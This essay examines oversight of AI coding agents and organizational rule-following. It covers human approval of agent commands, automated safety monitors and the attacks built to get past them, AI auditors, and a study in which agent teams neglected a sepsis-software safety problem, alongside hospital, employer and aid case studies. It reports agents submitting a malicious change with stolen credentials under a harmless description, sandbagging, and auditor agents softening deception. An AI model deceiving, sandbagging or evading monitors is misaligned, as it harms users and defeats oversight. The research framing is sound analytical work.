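Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About half of command-line users had also written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks turned off.

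These figures suggest that many people were approving commands without reviewing them carefully, but they don't show how many harmful commands those people approved. If 5 of 1,000 commands are harmful, a reviewer who refuses 7% at random stops an average of 0.35 harmful commands (5 × 0.07) and has a 70% chance of stopping none (0.93⁵). Other reviewers with similar refusal rates could do much better or worse.

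| Reviewer | Requests refused | Refusal rate | Harmful requests stopped, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses at random | 70 | 7% | 0.35 on average |
| Refuses anything doubtful, including all the harmful requests | 70 | 7% | 5 |
| Refuses only the harmful requests | 5 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Refuses only commands that look unfamiliar, all of them harmless | 70 | 7% | 0 |

The best reviewer in the table approves 99.5% of requests. A company that required a minimum refusal rate from its staff would penalize that reviewer and could accept the one who refuses at random. The same caution applies to a more encouraging figure from Anthropic, that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before it started work. Users evidently read plans more carefully than single commands, but they may have rejected many of the plans over matters of taste.

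### Planted test cases

Evaluators can measure detection directly by planting requests known to be harmful. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

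The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. Anthropic was also studying its own product and wanted to replace the permission requests. Even so, sampling error can't explain a result this low, because the margin with this many testers is only about two percentage points.

An employer could run a similar test continuously. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether users catch them. It also suggests tracking whether users disagree with the agent less over time, but a decline is harder to interpret because the agent may have improved. An employer can also reward reviewers for catching planted errors, which gives them a reason to refuse, and a missed error can serve as the kind of reminder that seemed to help Dissanayake's participants.

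The results for one person would be imprecise. A reviewer who catches half of all harmful requests in the long run could easily catch anywhere from 6 to 14 of 20 planted ones. Employers would do better to pool results across a team than to rank individuals. They would also need to vary the planted cases, or reviewers might learn to recognize them and go on approving everything else.

Asking for approval less often may also help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that reviewers' attention is limited, so that past a certain point, sending them more actions makes the system less safe. Anthropic's detection rates can illustrate this. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and that a reviewer stops 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. If every action needs approval and the harmful ones are evenly spread, the reviewer stops on average

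(1 × 17%) + (9 × 5%) = 0.62

If a filter sends the reviewer only the 50 riskiest actions, and these include 8 of the 10 harmful ones, the reviewer stops 17% of those 8, or 1.36 on average. Reviewing a tenth as many requests more than doubles the number of harmful actions stopped. But more than eight of the ten still go ahead, so reducing fatigue is far from enough if even a fresh reviewer misses most harmful actions.

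### Replacing the person with an automated check

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, another AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In the test with planted commands, the automated check blocked 89% of them. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and let through only 6 that they had refused.

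The check first uses a fast filter to flag anything suspicious, and a slower stage then reasons about the flagged actions so that the system doesn't block too many harmless ones. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic didn't want the agent to persuade the reviewing model to approve something.

The check still makes mistakes. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions, it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's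 history. Apollo Research later built attacks to get past the check, and Anthropic's improvements reduced the share it missed from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic's decision counts against means-ends inversion, since the company stopped relying on a safeguard after finding that people weren't using it as intended. The company also had a commercial reason, because an agent that doesn't stop to ask gets more work done. The users who clicked through don't fit the definition of inversion either, since they wanted the agent to finish and didn't value approving for its own sake. Inversion is more likely in an organization that must have a person approve each action and treats the record of approvals as proof of oversight. Planted test cases would show whether the people approving actions are really checking them.

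Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment suggests that such reviews need more time and fewer interruptions than an ordinary permission request allows.

### AI agents as auditors

Investigators also use AI agents to examine what other agents have done, because people can't read all the records. For the Hugging Face investigation, the team from METR and Redwood Research received about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI's agents, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The team also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the team gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check.

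The investigators caught several errors by the analysis agents, some only after a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were investigating, which was a subtler problem. One of the attackers had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that summarized this did not make the deception clear. When the investigators had a second analysis agent check the summary, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents in the attack had approved the change.

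GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR saw no evidence that the analysis agents had lied but could not rule it out. METR thought a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of their errors. But no human team could have read the material in the time available.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured the accuracy of AI auditors on transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. With false alarms on 5% of innocent transcripts, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. In most of the sandbagging cases, researchers had told a model to do badly and then edited that instruction out of its reasoning. Spontaneous sandbagging might be harder to detect.

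A 5% rate of false alarms becomes a serious problem when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. The auditor flags 40 of these, along with about 500 transcripts without any, so only about one flag in 13 is correct. Whoever has to review the flags is then in the same position as the developer who sees mostly harmless requests. Hall and Thompson concluded that the models they tested were unsuitable where it is essential to catch nearly every case, but very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

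Even that use requires knowing the false-alarm rate precisely. If the rate in the example were 5.5% but the investigator assumed 5%, the investigator would estimate about 116 cases of sandbagging, more than twice the true number. Investigators could reduce this error by having people label a random sample of the transcripts from each new investigation.

### Do language models fill in forms for their own sake?

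An AI auditor might also produce a complete report that misses the point. *When the Means Become the End* (Lalitha, 2026) claims that language models do this systematically, and compares it to Merton's goal displacement. Lalitha asked a model to record why a paper mattered to a project. The model returned an accurate log entry with every section filled in, but the entry didn't clearly convey the one idea worth keeping. Lalitha hypothesizes that the more headings, length limits and required elements a request contains, the worse the result will serve its purpose.

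The evidence for this is very weak. The draft, which Lalitha wrote with Anthropic's Claude, reports one anecdote and no experiment. Its main support from other research is a 2023 study of web browsing, in which splitting the work between two prompts raised the score on long tasks from 7.4 to 38.2. That study changed how the work was divided, so it doesn't show that formatting requirements do harm. Lalitha also assumes that templates help people focus on the purpose of their work. The Nimrod's long and obscure safety case gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

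The claim is at least easy to test. Lalitha proposes giving models the same task with little, moderate or elaborate formatting, then checking whether readers can use the result for its stated purpose. To test the claim on AI auditors, an investigator could plant one serious fault in a set of transcripts, request some reports on a long template and others as free text, and compare how often each kind of report makes the fault clear.

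### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

There is much better evidence that agents can complete their assigned parts of a job while nobody looks after the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to single agents and to teams of a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. In one task they had to build software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

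With three of the five Claude models tested, the teams' software caught far fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' software. The difference was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview (the most capable model), about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for the other two. But Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the five on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, so greater capability didn't always make the problem worse.

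The researchers' main explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the average difference between teams and single agents on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where it consistently explained part of the difference for only one model.

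Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that keeping to an assigned part is often sensible, because an agent that interferes with everything can also cause harm. But an agent that sees the software failing patients and does nothing beyond its own module behaves much like the officials Merton described. The researchers tried several remedies.

| Change to the team | Result on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
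| A group chat for all the agents | Some improvement with two models |
| Another agent must approve each part | No reliable improvement |
| The same, with instructions to look for safety problems | No reliable improvement |
| Every programmer is told that safety is their responsibility | No reliable improvement |
| The manager writes a safety specification for everyone | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
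| One programmer is named safety lead and may change any file | Worked with three models, uneven with two |
| Both a safety lead and a safety specification | Worked reliably |

Giving one agent both the duty and the power to fix the whole system usually worked, but making everyone responsible did not. The specification seems to have helped in a different way, by making agents more cautious in their own parts without leading them to test the software more often. This may be why the combination was the most reliable. On the news task, the combination again worked best, though with Opus 4.6 it closed only part of the difference.

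Companies also name people responsible for safety, but this experiment can't show whether that works, because an AI safety lead has no career or relationships with colleagues to protect. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether the agents had tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it, so their explanation depends partly on an AI reviewer's judgments.

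## Comparisons of organizations that applied similar rules with different results

Researchers sometimes find organizations that adopted the same rule, or faced the same outside pressure, and got different results. The rule can't explain the difference, so the cause must be how the organizations used it or the organizations themselves. Separating those two is hard, because an organization that applies a rule well is often well run in other ways. Researchers can't change one feature of a mining company and keep everything else the same, as experimenters can with a team of AI agents.

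### One checklist, two results

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. Surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists go through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm the patient's identity, for example, and check that nobody has left a sponge inside.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced it with 3,955 treated afterwards. The share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the share who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. The share who received all six basic safety steps rose from 34% to 57%.

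Many health systems then adopted the checklist, and from July 2010 Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after the checklist was introduced at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. Yet hospitals across the province reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010.

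Near-perfect compliance with a flat outcome is the first sign of means-ends inversion, but there are several other explanations.

- **Staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks.** Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted the hospitals' figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory and fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Deaths fell only among those patients, though staff may also have skipped items mostly in the most urgent cases.
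- **The pilot hospitals took more care over introducing it.** Each had a local leader, learned where its own practice fell short, and adjusted the checklist to its routine. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals used some educational programme or other special measure.
- **The pilot may have exaggerated the benefit.** It had no control group, and people often work more carefully when they know they are in a study. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference, but staff knew about the study either way.
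- **Ontario had less room to improve.** About 61% of its operations were day surgery, compared with about 10% in the pilot, and its complication rate was already much lower.

The Ontario result is also consistent with a modest benefit. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which excludes the near-halving seen in the pilot but not a smaller reduction that would still save many lives. People who had helped introduce the checklist in Canada, and so had a stake in the answer, objected to the study's methods and conclusions in an article on Longwoods, a Canadian health-policy site.

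Ontario had policy-practice decoupling if staff ticked the boxes without talking to each other, and means-ends decoupling if they had the conversations but patients did no better. A hospital would report 98% compliance in either case, so the ministry's figure can't be used to distinguish the two. Observers at a random sample of operations could have seen whether the conversations took place.

Later studies suggest that the checklist can work when hospitals introduce it carefully. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) randomized the order in which surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals began using it, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary checklist programme, and their death rate after inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while the rate at the state's other hospitals did not improve. Because the South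 Carolina hospitals volunteered, a greater interest in safety may explain their improvement. Such a difference is less likely to explain the Norwegian result, because the specialties started in random order.

### Enabling and coercive rules

Adler and Borys's distinction between enabling and coercive procedures helps explain how the same checklist could be useful in one hospital and paperwork in another. They borrowed the idea from the design of machines. A designer can treat the operator as a source of error and leave as few choices as possible, or as someone who will need to understand the machine when it breaks down. Adler and Borys gave four features of an enabling procedure:

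1. **Repair.** People who use the procedure can fix its faults and suggest improvements.
2. **Internal transparency.** They can see how it works and why each step is there.
3. **Global transparency.** They can see how their part fits into the whole process.
4. **Flexibility.** They can depart from it when the situation calls for that, and others learn from the departure.

A coercive procedure lacks these. Its authors explain little, and managers treat any departure as disobedience.

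An enabling procedure can still be very strict. General Motors closed its car plant in Fremont, California, in 1982, after years of strikes and absenteeism. Two years later it reopened the plant with Toyota as a joint venture called NUMMI, which rehired most of the old workforce. Adler found that NUMMI specified each job down to the second, but the workers timed the jobs and wrote the instructions themselves, and could change the instructions if they found a better way. Absenteeism fell from at least 20% to 3 or 4%, and quality rose to among the best in General Motors. Some of the change may have happened because the workers had lost their jobs once and now had a promise of job security.

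The pilot hospitals' checklist was closer to the enabling type, since each hospital adapted it and knew which weaknesses it was meant to fix. But the distinction doesn't fully explain the results in Ontario, where hospitals could write their own versions. At least nine did, and results varied little with the version used.

These comparisons also risk circular reasoning if researchers call a rule enabling because it worked. A fair test would record, before the results are known, who may change the rule, whether its users know its purpose, and what happens to someone who departs from it.

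### Naming someone who is responsible

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, compared seven measures that American employers had used to bring more women and Black people into management, using data covering 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They asked each employer when it had adopted each measure, then matched the answers with the workforce figures it had to file with the federal government every year. The outcome data therefore didn't depend on the employer's opinion of its own programme.

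The table shows the estimated change in each group's share of managers. A 10% rise means, for example, from 20% of managers to 22%.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee or task force | +14% | +30% | +10% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +9% | +14% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +8% | No clear change | +4% |
| Mentoring | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |
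| Networking groups | +7% | No clear change | −10% |
| Rating managers on diversity | +5% | No clear change | −8% |
| Diversity training | No clear change | −6% | No clear change |

The first three measures make somebody responsible for the result. Federal rules, for instance, directed contractors to assign their affirmative action plan to a staff member with authority, resources and access to top management. These measures had the broadest benefits, though the absolute changes were often small. The 30% rise for Black women was from 1.4% of managers to 1.8%.

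Making someone responsible for diversity also made other programmes work better. Kalev and colleagues' estimates imply that mentoring raised the odds of a manager being a Black woman by about 35% at workplaces where someone had that responsibility. Mentoring had no clear effect on Black women where nobody did. Adding programmes was no substitute, since having one or two was no better for Black women than having none.

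Outside checks also seem to have mattered. Federal contractors had a legal duty to practise affirmative action, but signing a contract did not by itself increase diversity. Federal compliance reviews did increase the representation of white women and Black men. After diversity training, white women's share of management fell at employers without federal contracts and rose at those with them.

Employers who cared more about diversity may have been more likely both to appoint committees and to promote women. Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself over time, which removes the effect of any commitment that stayed constant. They also checked for signs of an earlier event, such as a looming lawsuit, that might have caused both changes. These checks make employers' commitment a less likely explanation but don't rule it out. A new chief executive could appoint a committee and start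 promoting women in the same year, and the comparison would then overstate the committee's effect.

The study also doesn't show how the responsible people spent their time. In *Rage against the Iron Cage*, Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev (2015) used data from 816 workplaces and offered a theory of why some measures backfire. They argued that managers come to support a goal when they help to pursue it, for example by recruiting at historically Black colleges, and resist rules that limit their discretion, such as compulsory job tests. In one of their examples, managers at a meatpacking company in the 1950s told Black workers they had failed a test that the managers hadn't marked, and promoted white workers without testing them.

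Dobbin and colleagues concluded that some popular rules against discrimination instead trigger it. They couldn't observe managers' resistance directly, so they inferred it from which rules preceded gains or losses. The meatpacking managers discriminated by using freedom that the test was supposed to remove, so this conclusion doesn't imply that managers should simply have more freedom. Dobbin and colleagues expected rules to work better when a diversity manager or a regulator was watching.

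### Four multinationals under similar pressure

*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* looks more closely at how companies find out whether their programmes work. Andromachi Athanasopoulou and three colleagues studied the social and environmental programmes of four large multinationals, using 81 interviews and 70 documents. They gave the companies the pseudonyms SouthMining, NorthMining, WaterCo and TobaCo (a tobacco company). Managers at all four named regulators as the strongest outside pressure, followed by society at large and then competitors.

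SouthMining and WaterCo let local managers learn what was happening around their sites and adapt company practices to it. NorthMining and TobaCo wanted consistency, so headquarters set standards and checked that each site followed them. The companies differed in degree. Eight of 22 people interviewed at SouthMining and five of 22 at WaterCo said lower-level managers played a critical role, compared with none of 18 at NorthMining and one of 18 at TobaCo.

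SouthMining's HIV programme is an example of the first approach. The company consulted local people and became the first mining company in its region to treat infected employees. Within three years about 86% of its HIV-positive employees had registered, and nearly half of those had started treatment. (The researchers altered published figures by up to 10% to protect the companies' identities.)

NorthMining partnered with the authorities in a poor region so that its mine would benefit local people. The authorities were corrupt, and most of the tax money left the region. Residents occupied the mine, the government sent in troops, and many people died. "We obeyed all the laws, we paid all the taxes," the company's head of legal affairs recalled. This is a severe case of means-ends decoupling, because the company did what it had promised but did not learn where the money was going until it was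 too late.

The researchers could judge the results of 13 programmes. They counted a programme as successful if both managers and the people it was meant to help thought it had worked. In three cases managers were satisfied but the intended beneficiaries were not, so the researchers counted those programmes as failures. Five of seven programmes succeeded at SouthMining and WaterCo, compared with one of six at the other two companies. If success had nothing to do with the company, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise about 8% of the time.

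The exceptions support the explanation better than the totals do. Staff had gathered local knowledge in NorthMining's one successful programme, but not in SouthMining's one failure, a whistleblowing scheme for safety. Among the 11 programmes with enough information to judge, all those that produced local knowledge succeeded and the rest failed. Readers should be cautious about this perfect match because the same researchers judged both the knowledge and the outcome. They also developed their theory from these cases, so they still need to test it on new ones.

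The programmes also differed in difficulty. TobaCo was trying to end child labour on farms it didn't own, which is harder than treating one's own employees. Managers at SouthMining and WaterCo were more likely to believe that responsible behaviour would eventually pay for itself, which may have given them time to ask whether a programme worked. Managers at the other two companies mostly saw responsible behaviour as protection against risk and wanted evidence to show shareholders and the media.

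This way of working is harder for outsiders to monitor. A rating agency can easily check that 50 sites follow one policy, but it can't easily tell whether 50 different policies are sensible adaptations or excuses. Athanasopoulou and her colleagues advise outside evaluators to ask who gathers the local information, who may change a practice, and what the company learned from its failures.

### Aid projects run by targets or by judgment

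The political scientist Dan Honig studied a similar question with much more data in *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), which compares over 14,000 projects run by nine aid agencies. Some agencies controlled projects from headquarters with targets and frequent reports, while others gave staff in the country more discretion. Honig also compared American and British projects in Liberia and South Africa. The American agency, USAID, had to satisfy a sceptical Congress, so its staff had a strong reason to prefer results they could count, such as the number of officials trained.

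Projects did worse in unpredictable countries whoever ran them, but the decline was smaller when field staff had more freedom. This advantage was greater for work that is hard to measure, such as making a ministry more competent. Targets worked well for building roads, where anyone can see how many kilometres are finished.

The agencies rated the success of their own projects. Honig compared projects within each agency, so an agency that always rated generously would not distort the result. But an agency that trusted its field staff might also have rated projects more leniently in difficult countries. Such agencies may also attract better staff, so giving the same freedom to another agency's staff might achieve less.

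### How Wijen's trade-off fares

Wijen predicted that in opaque fields, strict and uniform rules raise compliance but make the goal harder to achieve. Honig's results fit this prediction best, including its restriction to opaque fields, because tight control did relatively badly where results were hard to see and well where they were easy to see.

The four multinationals fit Wijen's argument less well. Those with consistent rules had worse results, but the companies imposed the rules on themselves under similar outside pressure, so the comparison can't show whether stricter regulators would have worsened the results. Ontario had high compliance and little change in outcome, as Wijen would expect, but its rule was not very uniform, and the Norwegian hospitals did well with the same kind of checklist.

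Kalev and colleagues' results partly contradict him. Federal reviews added pressure to comply, and diversity rose. This may be because the regulator tracked the outcome itself, by requiring employers to report how many women and Black people they employed, and let each employer choose how to improve the figure. Similarly, very detailed rules did no harm at NUMMI when the people following them could rewrite them. Being strict about methods may therefore do more damage than being strict about results. A proper test would vary the strictness of a rule while measuring both compliance and achievement, which none of these studies did.

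### What an AI company or regulator could copy

Assigned responsibility is the easiest of these designs to copy, and it requires very little from outsiders. An AI developer could make one person answerable for, say, the share of its agents' activity that its monitors cover, and give that person a budget, access to the board and the power to stop a training run. An auditor can check each of these and ask when the person last used the power to stop a run. Naming a safety lead also helped the teams of AI agents that Srinivasan and colleagues tested. But if a regulator only required companies to name someone, some appointees would probably have a title and no power.

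Letting teams adapt their safety tests to each product would make results harder for outsiders to compare. Suppose a developer runs the same 100 tests on every product, and a typical product passes 80%. The margin of error on one product's result is about 8 percentage points. If each team replaces 70 of the tests with its own, only 30 remain comparable, and the margin grows to about 14 points. The new tests may be much better at finding that product's faults, but with the wider margin, outsiders would find it harder to see that one product is less safe than another.

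Adapting a test can also hide a lower standard. To guard against this, a team could write down why it is changing a test and what it expects to happen, then record the result. An auditor could pick some of these changes at random and run the old test alongside the new one. If products regularly fail the old tests and pass the new ones, the team should have to explain why.

Adapting a rule is a safeguard only if people can learn whether the change worked. SouthMining could count how many employees were on treatment, but NASA took each safe landing as evidence that it could tolerate more O-ring damage. An AI developer could let teams freely adjust rules when it gets quick feedback on the results, such as how often a monitor raises a false alarm. It gets almost no feedback on whether a safeguard would stop a catastrophe, so rules meant to prevent one should be much harder to change.

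Regulators could learn from Ontario not to rely on completion rates. If a government published the percentage of AI models that had a safety review before release, every company would soon report 100%. The government would learn more by sending observers to a random sample of the reviews, to see whether the reviewers had read the evidence and whether anything they said could still change the decision. Observers would need access to confidential discussions, and people might behave better while being observed.
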